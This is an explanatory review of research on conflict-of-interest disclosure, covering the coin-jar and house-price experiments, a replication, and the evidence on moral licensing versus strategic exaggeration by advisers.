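# Does disclosing a conflict of interest make paid assessments more honest or less?

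## What is disclosure of a conflict of interest supposed to do?

A conflict of interest is a stake, usually money, that gives an assessor a reason to favour one answer regardless of the truth. Disclosure means telling the people who will use an assessment that the assessor has such a stake. Doctors, auditors, stock analysts and scientists all work under rules that require it, and regulators often try it before other remedies. Doubts about disclosure grew when Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported an experiment in which people advising others on the value of a jar of coins exaggerated more with disclosure than without it. The same doubts now apply where an AI developer pays the outside organisation that tests its models.

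Suppose a drug company pays a doctor a fee for each patient who joins its trial of a new arthritis treatment, and the doctor recommends the trial to a patient. The doctor is the adviser, meaning whoever gives the advice, rating, audit or evaluation, and the patient is the audience, meaning whoever relies on it. Suppose also that a colleague with the same knowledge but no fee at stake would have been lukewarm about the trial. The bias is how far the doctor's recommendation departs from the colleague's view in the direction that pays. The discount is how much less weight the patient gives the recommendation after learning of the fee. The American Medical Association's 2005 code of ethics requires doctors to tell patients about this kind of fee, as Sah (2023) recounts in *The paradox of disclosure*.

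The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter on medicine, supplies a standard definition, in which a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk of a secondary interest, such as income or promotion, swaying judgement about a primary one, such as the patient's welfare. A doctor who takes a fee and gives perfect advice still has a conflict, because the risk was there. Policies concentrate on money because people can count and compare it, and the chapter does not claim that money corrupts more than ambition does.

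Outsiders can rarely establish a professional's motive. Most patients cannot judge medical advice either, and the experts who can may find the fault only after it has done harm. These limits weaken the objection, which professionals sometimes raise, that others should examine their record or the advice itself, not their finances. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, make the same point in economic terms. A law can require a carmaker to disclose a fuel-economy figure because an engineer can check it. Nobody can check whether a doctor sincerely believes that a patient suits a trial, but the doctor's fee is on record, so a law can require the doctor to disclose it.

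Some industries earn most of their income this way. Credit rating agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and investors rely on those opinions. Hamilton (2011), summarising a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), contrasts agencies paid by the borrower with agencies paid by subscribers who read the ratings. The first model is called issuer-pays, a term that also covers any other case in which the party being assessed pays the assessor. Companies pay their auditors in the same way. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that the firms that sold mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis could hire and fire the agencies that rated those securities.

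### Bias without dishonesty

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, think that conflicted advisers usually believe their own advice. Their typical doctor knows that treatment B pays more than treatment A, sincerely asks which is best for the patient, finds the evidence unclear, and concludes that it could well be B. They think it is less common for a doctor to know that A is best for the patient and choose B for the money.

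Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which shares its title with the 2005 paper, reviews research showing that self-interest affects which evidence people look for, how they remember it and how they weigh it, often without their noticing. Even when people try to predict what a neutral outsider would consider fair, their predictions favor themselves. Sah gives an example from personal experience. As young doctors in Britain, Sah and colleagues accepted stationery and meals from drug company representatives, confident that their professionalism would protect them from influence. Later, as a consultant to the industry, Sah saw how carefully companies planned those encounters and calculated the return on them.

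Sincerity makes it harder for disclosure to work, because an adviser who feels honest sees no bias to restrain. Cain explains that people who think of conflicts as a matter of corruption will also underestimate how biased the advice is when they see no sign of corruption.

### How disclosure became the usual remedy

Recent American scandals over conflicts of interest have repeatedly led to more disclosure. By 2000 many accounting firms were earning more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients, so the SEC required audit firms to disclose what each client paid them and for which services. Enron, the energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose hundreds of millions of dollars in overstated profits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 devoted a whole title to further disclosure requirements. Less than a month before Enron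 filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed it still rated its shares "Buy" or "Strong Buy", while investment banks, which employed such analysts, had collected $323 million in underwriting fees from the company since 1986. Cain, who recounts this history, reports that the main policy response to analysts' conflicts was again disclosure, with business channels such as CNBC requiring analysts to declare their conflicts on air.

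The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 put industry payments to American doctors on a public website, including payments as small as around $10. Loewenstein and colleagues surveyed business, government, the media and universities, and found in 2011 that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest included disclosure or consisted only of disclosure.

The most obvious reason to choose disclosure is cost. It needs little regulation and is cheaper than more thorough remedies, according to EASE's *Consequences of conflict of interest disclosure* (2012), a notice to science editors about a medical-journal article by Loewenstein, Sah and Cain. Removing the conflict can mean reorganizing an institution. To stop doctors profiting from the treatments they recommend, for instance, a health system might have to send every patient to one doctor for diagnosis and another for treatment.

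Disclosure also preserves patients' choice. A ban on referral fees might close a trial that some patients would gladly join, but if the fee is disclosed instead, they can still join. Loewenstein and his two colleagues stress this advantage in their 2014 review. All three describe themselves as strong supporters of transparency, and one of them, Sunstein, had promoted disclosure while working in the Obama White House.

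Disclosure also appeals to the people with the conflict, because they get to keep the money. Cain observes that drug companies have often backed disclosure laws because the alternative was to cut the financial ties. When Congress moved to stop accounting firms from auditing and advising the same client, the firms insisted for years that disclosure would be enough, but they lost. Disclosure can even protect the party that makes it, as when tobacco companies fought lawsuits by pointing to the warning labels on their own packets.

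Regulators sometimes go beyond disclosure. Under Rule 17g-5, the SEC requires rating agencies to disclose and manage some conflicts and forbids others. For example, an employee who takes part in sales and marketing may not also take part in deciding ratings. But when an issuer pays for the rating of an asset-backed security, the rule permits the payment and imposes duties to disclose information.

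### The routes to help and to harm

In the standard account, disclosure works by telling the audience about the conflict so that they discount the advice. Cain lists three requirements for this: the audience must estimate whether and how much the conflict has affected the advice, they must correct for that amount, and the disclosure must do no damage of its own that they leave uncorrected. The arthritis patient would have to work out what the doctor would have said without the fee, which is close to the question the patient came to ask the doctor.

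Disclosure could also change the adviser's behavior, which would require no skill from the patient. A doctor who must reveal the fee may hold back because a glowing recommendation might now look suspect, or because disclosing the fee reminds the doctor of the duty to the patient. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that providers of information often react to disclosure rules more than audiences do. They call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. One of their examples is calorie labelling. Most studies found that diners barely responded to it, yet fast-food chains in places with labelling laws added more healthy main dishes than chains elsewhere. The change in average calories per main dish did not differ between the two groups, so the chains' reaction was real but partly cosmetic.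 Menus are also only loosely comparable to a doctor's advice.

Better still, disclosure may lead the adviser to refuse the conflict. A doctor who wants patients to trust a recommendation can turn down the fee and have nothing to declare. Sah adds that advisers are more likely to refuse if they know, when the money is offered, that they will have to disclose it. Often the duty to disclose comes up only later. Advisers cannot refuse some conflicts, such as that of a surgeon who earns a living from surgery.

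Regulators and competitors can also use the information. A regulator with a register of payments can look for patterns that no single patient would see, and a competitor can advertise that it takes no such money. An American rule that requires employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals seems to have had more effect where a union could interpret the information. Competition can help only if customers have alternatives. In credit ratings, S&P, Moody's and Fitch had 94.15% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023 (SEC, 2025).

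Against these stand the ways in which disclosure could do harm, several of which the later experiments set out to test:

- Through moral licensing, an adviser who has owned up to a conflict feels freer to act on it, since the audience "has been warned".
- Through strategic exaggeration, an adviser who expects a discount overstates the advice further to make up for it.
- The audience may discount too little, because a number or a recommendation keeps its pull on people's judgement even when they know it is unreliable.
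- Some people may trust the adviser more, taking the disclosure as a mark of honesty or the payment as a mark of professional standing.
- Under the burden of disclosure, the patient trusts the advice less but follows it anyway, because refusing would suggest that the doctor is corrupt or cost the doctor the fee.
- An audience may overreact and throw away good advice, like a sick patient who stops seeing the doctor altogether.
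- Advice travels further than the warning attached to it, so people who hear it second-hand may have nothing to correct for.
- Disclosure may take the place of efforts to remove the conflict, which Cain and Banker consider perhaps the most consequential harm of all.

### Bias minus discount

Most of these routes act on one of two quantities. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, built a conceptual model of how disclosure affects advisers and audiences together, and its core reduces to a subtraction:

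audience's error = bias − discount

As an invented example, suppose a house is worth 100 and the adviser earns more when the buyer overestimates its value. Without disclosure, the adviser says 110, a bias of 10. The buyer, mildly sceptical by habit, takes off 4 and settles on 106, an error of 6. The error after disclosure depends on how the adviser and the buyer each respond.

| Invented case | Adviser says | Bias | Discount | Buyer believes | Error |
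| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 110 | 10 | 4 | 106 | 6 too high |
| Disclosure, adviser exaggerates more | 116 | 16 | 8 | 108 | 8 too high |
| Disclosure, adviser holds back | 106 | 6 | 8 | 98 | 2 too low |
| Disclosure, adviser becomes fully honest | 100 | 0 | 8 | 92 | 8 too low |

When the adviser exaggerates more, the buyer is twice as wary as before but still ends up worse off, because the discount grew by 4 while the bias grew by 6. As long as the buyer is still overestimating, disclosure helps only if it adds more to the discount than to the bias. When the adviser holds back, the buyer overcorrects by 2, a smaller error than the original 6. In the last row, disclosure completely removes the adviser's bias, but the buyer doesn't know this and ends up further from the truth than at the start.

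An experiment that measures only the adviser or only the audience therefore cannot settle whether disclosure protects anyone. Cain notes that if the adviser cannot exaggerate any further, even a small discount by the audience is likely to do some good. A large discount may not be enough if the adviser can still exaggerate much more.

The discount in this sum should be measured by what people do with advice rather than by how much they say they trust it. A patient who reports deep suspicion but still joins the trial has not discounted the advice in a way that affects the decision. Averages can also mislead. Cain expected disclosure to make people's judgements vary more, since they differ in how selfish they think an adviser is. If the bias is 8, and half the buyers ignore the warning while the other half subtract 16, the average error is zero but every buyer is wrong by 8.

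There are good theoretical reasons for bias to either rise or fall after disclosure. We need evidence of how much each quantity changes to know which row of the table describes a real doctor, auditor or rating agency.

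## Do advisers give more biased advice once their conflict is disclosed?

In the experiment that started the debate, advisers gave more biased advice once their conflict was disclosed, and the people they advised did not discount it enough to compensate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published that experiment, which used jars of coins, in 2005. They published a second version with house prices in 2011, which Sah repeated in 2019. The finding about advisers has held up better than the finding about the people they advised.

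In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 economic model of advice, a well-informed adviser sends a message to someone who has to estimate a quantity, and the message becomes less useful as their interests diverge. But the recipient knows the adviser's incentives from the start, so, as Cain points out, the model doesn't show what happens when disclosure reveals them. Both parties in the model are also purely selfish, so the adviser feels no guilt that disclosure could relieve.

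### The jar of coins

The experimenters recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and randomly assigned 67 to be advisers and 80 to be estimators, the audience for the advice. Six jars each held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers took turns examining each jar closely, knowing that its value lay between $10 and $30, and each wrote a suggested value on a report. The experimenter shuffled the reports, gave one to each estimator, and walked the jar across the room, where estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The estimators then wrote down their own figures. Participants used codes, so nobody knew who had advised whom.

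Estimators earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for bigger misses, and nothing if they missed by more than $5. The three conditions differed in how advisers earned their money and in what estimators knew about it:

- **Aligned pay (24 advisers).** Advisers earned money on the same scale as estimators, so both gained from accuracy. A note on the report told the estimator this.
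- **Conflict, not disclosed (22 advisers).** Advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot, from $1 for an overshoot of 50 cents to $5.50 for anything above $5. The report did not mention it.
- **Conflict, disclosed (21 advisers).** The pay was the same as in the second condition, but a note in large, bold, underlined type told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

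After each report, advisers also gave a private estimate of the jar and could earn up to $2 for accuracy. These estimates show roughly what each adviser believed. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the six rounds at random and paid everyone for that round, on top of a flat $7.50.

The average jar held $18.16. Advisers suggested an average of $16.48 when their pay was aligned, $20.16 when they had an undisclosed conflict, and $24.16 when the conflict was disclosed. They exaggerated their own private estimates by $0.82 with aligned pay, $3.32 with an undisclosed conflict, and $7.10 with a disclosed one, so exaggeration by conflicted advisers more than doubled with disclosure.

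To calculate the error (bias − discount) from these figures, we need a benchmark for what an honest, unconflicted adviser would have said. Advisers with aligned pay, who had good reason to be accurate, privately valued the average jar at $15.62. That is a better benchmark than the true value, because people tend to underestimate jars of coins.

| Condition | Adviser says | Bias | Discount | Estimator believes | Error |
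| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned pay | $16.48 | $0.86 | $2.27 | $14.21 | $1.41 too low |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 | $4.54 | $3.35 | $16.81 | $1.19 too high |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.16 | $8.54 | $6.02 | $18.14 | $2.52 too high |

Disclosure increased the bias in advisers' advice by $4.00 but increased estimators' discount by only $2.67, so the average error grew by $1.33. Suspicion explained only part of the discount. Estimators who knew they could trust the advice, because their advisers' pay was aligned with their own, still guessed $2.27 below it, presumably because the jar looked less valuable to them from across the room.

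The rise in the average estimate could easily be chance (p = 0.19, the probability of a gap at least this large if disclosure made no difference). There is stronger evidence that disclosure made estimators less accurate. Their typical error, in either direction, grew from $5.14 to $6.69 (p < 0.01), even though the average estimate with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the average true value. Inflated advice happened to offset a general tendency to guess low. This didn't help the estimators, because they earned money for being close on individual jars, where their errors were large.

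Estimators earned $1.59 a round without disclosure and $1.25 with it, while their advisers earned $1.50 without it and $1.86 with it. Both differences narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers). Cain also recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what advisers with aligned pay thought it was worth. Both differences were then statistically significant, with estimators' earnings falling from $1.89 to $1.42 under disclosure and advisers' rising from $2.08 to $2.60. The recalculation is a sensible way to remove the general underestimation, but the resulting earnings are hypothetical, and the real earnings provide weaker evidence.

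In the last three rounds, the experimenter announced each jar's true value after the estimates were in. This feedback did not raise estimators' earnings, which were slightly lower than in the first three rounds ($1.35 against $1.64). The difference was not significant, however, and three rounds are not many to learn from.

The underestimation is the main weakness of this design. When honest guesses run low, an adviser who inflates a suggestion may accidentally bring it closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly marks it down may end up further away.

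### House prices

The second experiment dealt with this problem by having people estimate something they could judge better, the sale prices of four houses near the Carnegie Mellon campus. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. The 261 participants, 126 advisers and 135 estimators, came from the Carnegie Mellon community. Cain and colleagues published the experiment in 2011, and Cain's dissertation describes the design and figures in full.

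Estimators received a photograph of each house, a map and basic facts such as its size, age and number of bedrooms. Advisers also received the tax authority's valuation of the house and the valuations and recent sale prices of comparable homes nearby. Estimators knew their advisers had this extra information. Advisers with aligned pay were fairly accurate. Their average private estimates were off by about $9,000 to $23,000, depending on the house.

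The experimenters made three other changes. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, so a bad suggestion could make the estimator trust the adviser less later. Advisers had to handwrite the disclosure directly under their suggestion, in a sentence beginning "As an advisor, I am required to inform you". The experimenters also added a fourth condition by having only half of the advisers with aligned pay disclose it, which let them separate the effect of disclosing a conflict from the effect of disclosing any incentive.

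Conflicted advisers again earned more when estimates were too high, from $1 if they were $5,000 over to $5.50 if they were $50,000 or more over. Each additional $5,000 added more to their pay than the last, whereas in the coin experiment each additional step added less. This gave advisers a stronger reason to aim for very large overestimates.

| Condition | Adviser's private estimate | Adviser says | Estimator believes | Estimator earns per house | Adviser earns per house |
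| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned pay, not disclosed | $202,978 | $204,331 | $202,529 | $1.86 | $1.86 |
| Aligned pay, disclosed | $200,529 | $204,640 | $203,835 | $1.86 | $1.86 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $203,205 | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 | $2.67 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $203,939 | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 | $2.98 |

Disclosing a conflict of interest raised advisers' average suggestion by about $19,300. Without disclosure, their suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by an average of $31,351, and with disclosure the gap grew to $51,562. Disclosure had almost no effect when advisers' pay was aligned with the interests of the people they advised.

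This time estimators clearly responded to the warning. Cain compared each estimator's figure with the advice that estimator received, and found that the average discount grew significantly, from $11,216 to $25,609. (These figures differ a little from the gaps in the table because nine advisers' reports went to two estimators each.) But the response was too small to offset the added bias. On the table's averages, the bias grew by about $19,300 and the discount by about $10,900, so estimates were about $8,400 higher than without disclosure.

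As with the coins, that rise in the average estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but the drop in estimators' earnings was (p < 0.05). They earned over a third less per house when the conflict was disclosed. Advisers earned 31 cents more, which could be chance.

In *A study of house prices* (2010), a summary from the University of Chicago, the researchers say that the benefits of disclosure "may outweigh the risks" if people can interpret what they are told and nobody treats disclosure as a substitute for removing the conflict. Cain's dissertation adds that disclosure should help people who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors and experienced attorneys. Home buyers are unlikely to know this, and most never learn what the houses they decided against eventually sold for, so they get less feedback than the estimators did.

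### The replication

In 2019, Sah published a direct replication of Cain and colleagues' study in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*. Sah kept the house-price task and the advisers' side of the design, with slight changes for the people receiving advice. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict. A public atlas of replications lists Sah's as the only replication of the study and classes it as successful.

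The replication found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving advice. There was no clear sign that it led them to make higher estimates, become less accurate or discount the advice more, although discounting had increased significantly in Cain's dissertation. When Sah pooled the new data with the original study's, however, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure than without it.

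The pooled result on financial harm deserves less confidence than the result for advisers. Two separate experiments, with unconnected groups of participants, found that disclosure made advice more biased. The financial harm was significant in the original house-price study, and the pooled analysis includes that study's data. The pooled result therefore shows that the replication did not cancel out the earlier finding, but it isn't a second, independent demonstration of harm.

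Harm to the audience is harder to detect, perhaps because it depends on both how much advisers exaggerate and how much estimators believe them, and both vary from person to person. In the house-price experiment, the standard deviation of estimates (a measure of how widely they spread) was $43,613 with disclosure, about five times the $8,400 increase in the average estimate. An experiment of this size could easily miss a change that small.

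### How big is the effect?

Cain reports standard deviations, so we can express the differences as standardized effect sizes, meaning the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The effect of disclosure on how far advisers exceeded their private estimates is about 0.71 with coins and 0.45 with houses, both of which researchers would usually call medium-sized. If we picked one adviser at random from each conflicted group, the one whose conflict was disclosed would exaggerate more about two times out of three. Disclosure lowered estimators' earnings by about 0.46 standard deviations with coins and 0.48 with houses.

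These estimates are imprecise because there were around 20 advisers in each coin condition and around 40 in each house condition. The data are compatible with anything from a very small effect on advisers to a large one. The original tests also gained some precision by including advisers with aligned pay, whose suggestions varied much less. If we compare only the two conflicted groups, the difference in suggested dollar values has a p-value of about 0.07 in each experiment. The difference in exaggeration over private estimates has a p-value of about 0.03 for coins and 0.05 for houses. Neither original study would be convincing by itself, so the replication matters a good deal.

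Advisers may also have responded to disclosure in very different ways, which the averages don't show. With disclosure, the standard deviation of suggestions rose from $4.81 to $8.40 for coins and from about $36,000 to about $56,000 for houses. If every adviser had added the same amount, the spread would not have changed. It seems more likely that some advisers took disclosure as permission to go very high while others changed little, but averages and standard deviations aren't enough to confirm this. In the coin experiment, one adviser with a disclosed conflict suggested $4,000 for one jar and one cent for another, and the researchers left both figures out of the analysis.

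### Would real advisers behave this way?

The most obvious objection is that a conflicted adviser stood to gain very little, at most $5.50, and only if the right round came up in the draw. It is hard to say which way this distorts the results, because a surgeon or an auditor has far more to gain from biased advice but could also lose a licence or reputation, or possibly be sued. The advisers at Carnegie Mellon faced no such risks.

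They also had no professional training or duty to clients. In an interview with Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Sah observes that much of the earlier research on how disclosure affects advisers used non-experts playing the role. A student who has just been made an adviser may treat the task as a game in which exaggeration is fair, while a doctor who has spent years learning to put patients first may not.

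Cain and Banker defend the original experiments for measuring bias that advisers could plausibly deny. An adviser who knew only that a jar held between $10 and $30 could suggest $24, and no one could prove the suggestion was dishonest. A doctor who recommends a profitable treatment in an uncertain case is in a similar position. Cain and Banker think this makes the experiments more realistic than later ones in which feedback exposed advisers as liars.

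The private estimates show that the advisers mostly knew they were exaggerating. Those who suggested $24.16 for the average jar privately valued it at $16.95. With houses, private estimates were almost identical in all four conditions, while suggestions differed by up to $51,000. So the experiments mainly measure deliberate exaggeration that nobody could prove. The sincere bias that Cain and Banker consider more common in medicine would show up as a shift in the private estimates. The coin results hint at such a shift, since conflicted advisers privately valued the jars at over a dollar more than advisers with aligned pay did, but the difference was not significant and disclosure added only 16 cents to it. This evidence doesn't settle whether disclosure makes sincere bias worse.

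Estimators also could not punish an adviser by leaving. In the coin experiment they received advice from a shuffled pile, and in the house-price experiment they had to keep the same adviser throughout. In most markets, customers can go elsewhere, and the fear of losing them might keep advisers honest.

Deck and Tracy (2021) tested this in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* with 72 people at Chapman University, half of them advisers and half clients. In each round, two advisers estimated the values of the same two jars, A and B. Each client looked at the advisers' average star ratings from earlier rounds, picked one adviser, read that adviser's two estimates and chose a jar. The client's payoff for the round was the value of that jar. The client then learned what the chosen jar held, got a rough indication of the other jar's value, and rated the adviser from one to five stars. An adviser earned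 75 cents for each client who picked them and another 50 cents if the client chose jar A. The two conditions differed only in whether clients knew about the 50 cents.

The ratings gave advisers an incentive to be careful, since an extra star over the rival raised an adviser's chance of being picked by about 32 percentage points. Deck and Tracy could measure bias by comparing an adviser's two estimates of the same jar, which served as jar A in one round and jar B in another. Without disclosure, advisers showed no sign of bias, valuing a jar 11 cents lower when it was the one that paid them, a difference well within chance. With disclosure, they valued a jar 52 cents higher when it paid them.

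Disclosing the conflict did not make clients more cautious. Given the same pair of estimates, clients who knew about it were about 10 percentage points less likely to choose jar B, which paid the adviser nothing extra. Deck and Tracy suggest that clients did not fully appreciate the conflict and may have wanted to help the adviser earn the bonus. Advisers' ratings were only slightly lower with disclosure, averaging 3.40 stars compared with 3.49 without. The average jar held almost $18, so a client with only a rough idea of the other jar's value had little chance of noticing a bias of 52 cents.

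This is weak evidence that the effect can persist when advisers compete for clients. In the strictest version of the analysis, which allows for repeated estimates by the same adviser, the 52-cent bias has a p-value of 0.099. The gap between the two conditions is more relevant, and it is about 63 cents. Based on the standard errors in that analysis, its plausible range is roughly −9 cents to $1.35, so we can't rule out that disclosure made no difference. Even if the effect is real, a bias of about 3% of the jar's value is much smaller than those in the original experiments.

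Disclosure may increase bias mainly where advice comes as a number or a degree of enthusiasm, as with a valuation, a price target or a score. Sah describes an experiment in which advisers instead recommended one of two die-roll lotteries, A or B. Lottery A was worth more than twice as much on average, but conflicted advisers received a reward only if the other person chose B. About 85% of them recommended B, and disclosure made no significant difference to that figure. This may be partly because most were already recommending B and, unlike someone putting a price on a house, could not exaggerate their advice any further.

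Finally, the experimenters assigned these advisers their conflict, dictated any disclosure, and gave them no way to refuse the extra money. In later experiments, in which people judged grids of dots, some advisers could refuse it.

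## Is the extra bias a moral licence or a strategy?

Nobody has clearly established why advisers exaggerate more when the audience knows about their conflict. Cain and colleagues proposed two motives. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel it is acceptable to mislead an audience that has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which they inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect the audience to apply. Either motive could have produced the inflated coin and house values. The direct evidence for both is thin, and an experiment that tried to measure both found neither.

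### What each motive predicts

It helps to split an adviser's number into two parts:

advice = the estimate the adviser wants the audience to reach + the discount the adviser expects

As an invented example, suppose an adviser privately thinks that a jar holds $17 and gains if the estimator guesses higher.

| Invented case | Estimate the adviser wants | Discount the adviser expects | Adviser says |
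| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure | $20 | $2 | $22 |
| Disclosure, strategy only | $20 | $5 | $25 |
| Disclosure, licence only | $23 | $2 | $25 |

The strategic adviser wants the same outcome as before and adds $3 because the estimator will probably take off $3 more. The morally licensed adviser expects the same discount as before but now feels comfortable giving an estimate of $23.

An experimenter could distinguish moral licence from strategy by changing how much advisers expect estimators to discount their advice. If advisers learned that estimators never read the warnings, those exaggerating strategically would have nothing to compensate for and would go back to $22, while those who felt licensed by disclosing should still say $25. The experimenter could also make estimators sceptical without any disclosure, perhaps by showing them a news story about dishonest advisers. Advisers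 who knew about the story would exaggerate more if they were acting strategically, but not if they needed to disclose a conflict to feel licensed.

The test with unread warnings does not cleanly separate moral licence from strategy. Cain and Banker describe morally licensed advisers as feeling less obliged to help people who, after a warning, can help themselves. An adviser who knows that nobody read the warning can hardly think that, so this kind of licence might disappear when warnings go unread. A licence that comes from having been honest about the money would remain.

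The two motives affect the audience differently and call for different remedies. If advisers exaggerate only to offset the discount they expect from the audience, and they predict it correctly, the average estimate stays at $20. Individual estimates may still become less accurate, since some people will discount too much and others too little. An adviser who feels morally licensed to exaggerate pushes the average up. Telling advisers how little most audiences discount would remove the strategic reason to exaggerate, but not the sense of licence. To address that, a regulator would have to persuade advisers that filling in the disclosure form does not end their duty to the client.

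The original experiments fit either motive. In both, disclosure raised the advice by more than it raised the discount. If the advisers had been pure strategists with perfect foresight, the two would have risen by the same amount. Licensing could explain the excess, but so could strategists who overestimated how suspicious people would be. Chance could also explain it, because neither rise in the average estimate was statistically significant.

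Loewenstein and colleagues ask why advisers who can earn more by giving more biased advice don't exaggerate as much as possible even without disclosure. Something must hold them back, such as conscience, the fear that a wild number will look ridiculous, or the lack of further gain. The coin advisers' pay stopped rising once an estimate was more than $5 too high, so some of them may have aimed for an estimate about $5 too high. But if conscience was holding them back, disclosure could have weakened it, and the same adviser could have exaggerated both out of a sense of moral licence and as a strategy.

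### The motive studies of 2011

Cain and colleagues published two studies of these motives alongside their house-price experiment. In the study of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group toned their advice down because they expected people who knew about the conflict to dismiss advice that was too obviously exaggerated. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strategic restraint.

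An adviser who expects people to subtract a fixed amount should exaggerate more, while one who expects them to reject any number that looks inflated should exaggerate less, so we can't predict from strategy alone whether disclosure will increase the average bias. We would expect advisers' numbers to become more spread out, as they did in both the coin and house experiments.

In the licensing study, participants rated how ethical it was to deliberately mislead someone about the number of jelly beans in a jar by giving advice outside a range that contained the true number. They judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for moral licensing.

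The ratings are good evidence that people consider it less serious to mislead someone who has been warned, which is the belief that would license biased advice. They are weaker evidence that this belief changes what people do, because people often act differently from how they say one should. The ratings do not fully exclude strategy either. People might judge the deception less serious because a warned person will probably discount the advice and come to less harm, in which case the expected discount is part of the moral judgement. The study also concerned deliberate deception. Cain and Banker think that licensing may work unintentionally too, by making advisers less careful to restrain themselves, and ratings of a plain lie cannot measure that effect.

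Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, came closer to separating the motives. They ran an experiment in which advisers could gain by misleading a decision-maker, and recorded how the advisers expected decision-makers to react. This let them distinguish advisers who were compensating for an expected discount from those who felt freer to deceive. They found no sign of either, as advisers did not expect disclosure to change decision-makers' reactions very much and did not find deception more acceptable after it. Deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure.

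The finding about acceptability conflicts with the 2011 ratings. The rest of the result fits strategy slightly better than licensing. Advisers who expect little extra discount have little reason to exaggerate, and these advisers did not become more deceptive. If admitting the conflict gave them a moral licence, they should have become more deceptive anyway. But since disclosure did not increase bias in this experiment, we cannot use these results to determine what caused the increase in the experiments that found one.

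### How reliable is moral licensing?

Research on other kinds of behavior can help show how much moral licensing might explain here. Cain cites a 2001 paper by Monin and Miller, who found that people were more likely to act on racist or sexist stereotypes just after they had a chance to show they were egalitarian. By 2010, psychologists had reported similar effects in politics, charity and consumer choice, but they had not settled how licensing works. A good deed might earn moral credit that offsets a later bad one, or it might serve as a credential that changes how the later act looks, so that a questionable remark no longer seems prejudiced. Disclosure fits the credential explanation better, because admitting to a fee does not make up for a slanted recommendation but may make the recommendation seem fair.

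Early meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found a modest licensing effect. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) reviews them, starting with a 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues that covered 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had done a good deed would, about 59% of the time, behave worse than a random person who had not. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) found nearly the same average, 0.32, with stronger effects in Western samples.

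Those averages are probably too high. The typical study in the 2015 analysis had about 80 participants, but an experiment needs about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. When studies are that small, those that reach statistical significance tend to have overestimated the effect by chance, and journals are more likely to publish them. Published studies of licensing reported larger effects than unpublished ones. In 2019, two standard corrections for this publication bias reduced the average to −0.05, which amounts to no effect, and 0.18, which is a small effect.

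Large replications have had mixed results. In a 2009 experiment, people who had just described themselves in flattering terms gave less to charity. Much larger replications of that experiment and a related one on cooperation found no licensing. But Donnelly counts Many Labs 3, a project in which about 20 university laboratories ran the same set of experiments, as a success for licensing.

The newest meta-analyses suggest that the licensing effect depends heavily on the situation. Ferguson and colleagues (2024) analysed 217 effect sizes from 31,242 people and found that good deeds reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured whether people then behaved badly, rather than whether they failed to do more good. Exaggerating for money would count as bad behaviour.

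*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) covers 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compares those in which someone observed the participants with those in which nobody did.

| Participants | Average effect | After correcting for publication bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Not observed | 0.13 | −0.01 |

After the correction, the evidence favored an effect by about nine to one when participants were observed, and favored no effect by about the same margin when they were not. This suggests that people use good deeds to manage what others think of them. It remains unclear whether good deeds also ease private guilt, as Cain's account of disclosure assumes.

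It is hard to say which row applies to advisers. In the coin and house experiments, they took part under codes, so no estimator could identify them, but they knew that an estimator would read their report. A doctor who discloses a fee and then recommends the trial does so face to face with the patient, which is closer to the observed experiments. If licensing is mostly about reputation, the licence is also rather strategic, because the doctor can answer any later complaint by pointing out that the patient knew about the fee.

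If moral licensing is weak in general, it is a less likely explanation for the extra bias, but still a possible one. In many licensing experiments, the good deed has little to do with the bad one, whereas advisers who disclose a conflict tell their audience to expect the same bias that the disclosure might excuse. Disclosure also requires little sacrifice and comes right before the advice. Donnelly lists studies in which good deeds that were recent or required little sacrifice led to licensing, while those that were distant or required more sacrifice led people to keep behaving well.

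Disclosure is also a poor match for the research on moral licensing because the experimenters dictated the disclosures. The advisers had not done anything especially decent, and few people would feel virtuous about following instructions. If these advisers did feel licensed to exaggerate, it was probably because their audience had been warned, not because they were proud of their honesty. A weak licensing effect in general also does not cast doubt on the exaggeration itself, which two experiments and a replication measured directly.

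### Crawford and Sobel's model of advice

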